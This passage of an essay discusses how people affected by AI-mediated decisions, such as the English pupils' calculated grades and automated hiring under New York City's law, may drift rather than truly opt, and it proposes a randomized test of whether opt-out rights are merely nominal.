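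*The Illusion of Opting in AI-Mediated Consequential Decisions* applies the philosopher Edna Ullmann-Margalit's distinction between opting and drifting to this problem. A person opts when she faces a life-changing choice and makes it her own, and drifts when she enters a new situation through inertia or because a procedure carries her along. Someone who follows an AI system's recommendation, or doesn't appeal its decision, may seem to have opted when she has only drifted. Offering more options doesn't necessarily help if the system has already shaped which of them look realistic.

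The argument mainly concerns decisions that set the course of a life, such as choosing a career, so it applies less well to a refused phone contract. It also doesn't estimate how often people drift. But its proposed remedies do fit the English pupils. One is to acknowledge and make up for the alternatives that people lost when a decision went wrong. For a pupil who missed a university place because of her calculated grade, a better grade in the autumn would not have been enough unless the university still had room for her.

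A right to opt out can be just as nominal, as it usually is under New York City's hiring law. Even where an employer offers another selection process, applicants may reasonably fear that asking for it will count against them or that the job will be gone by the time a person reads their file. If few of them opt out, the employer can't conclude that the rest accept the software. It could learn more by offering a random group of applicants a human assessment with the same deadline, without telling the assessor which applicants had asked for one. If applicants in that group opted out much more often, the earlier low rate would have reflected the risks of opting out.
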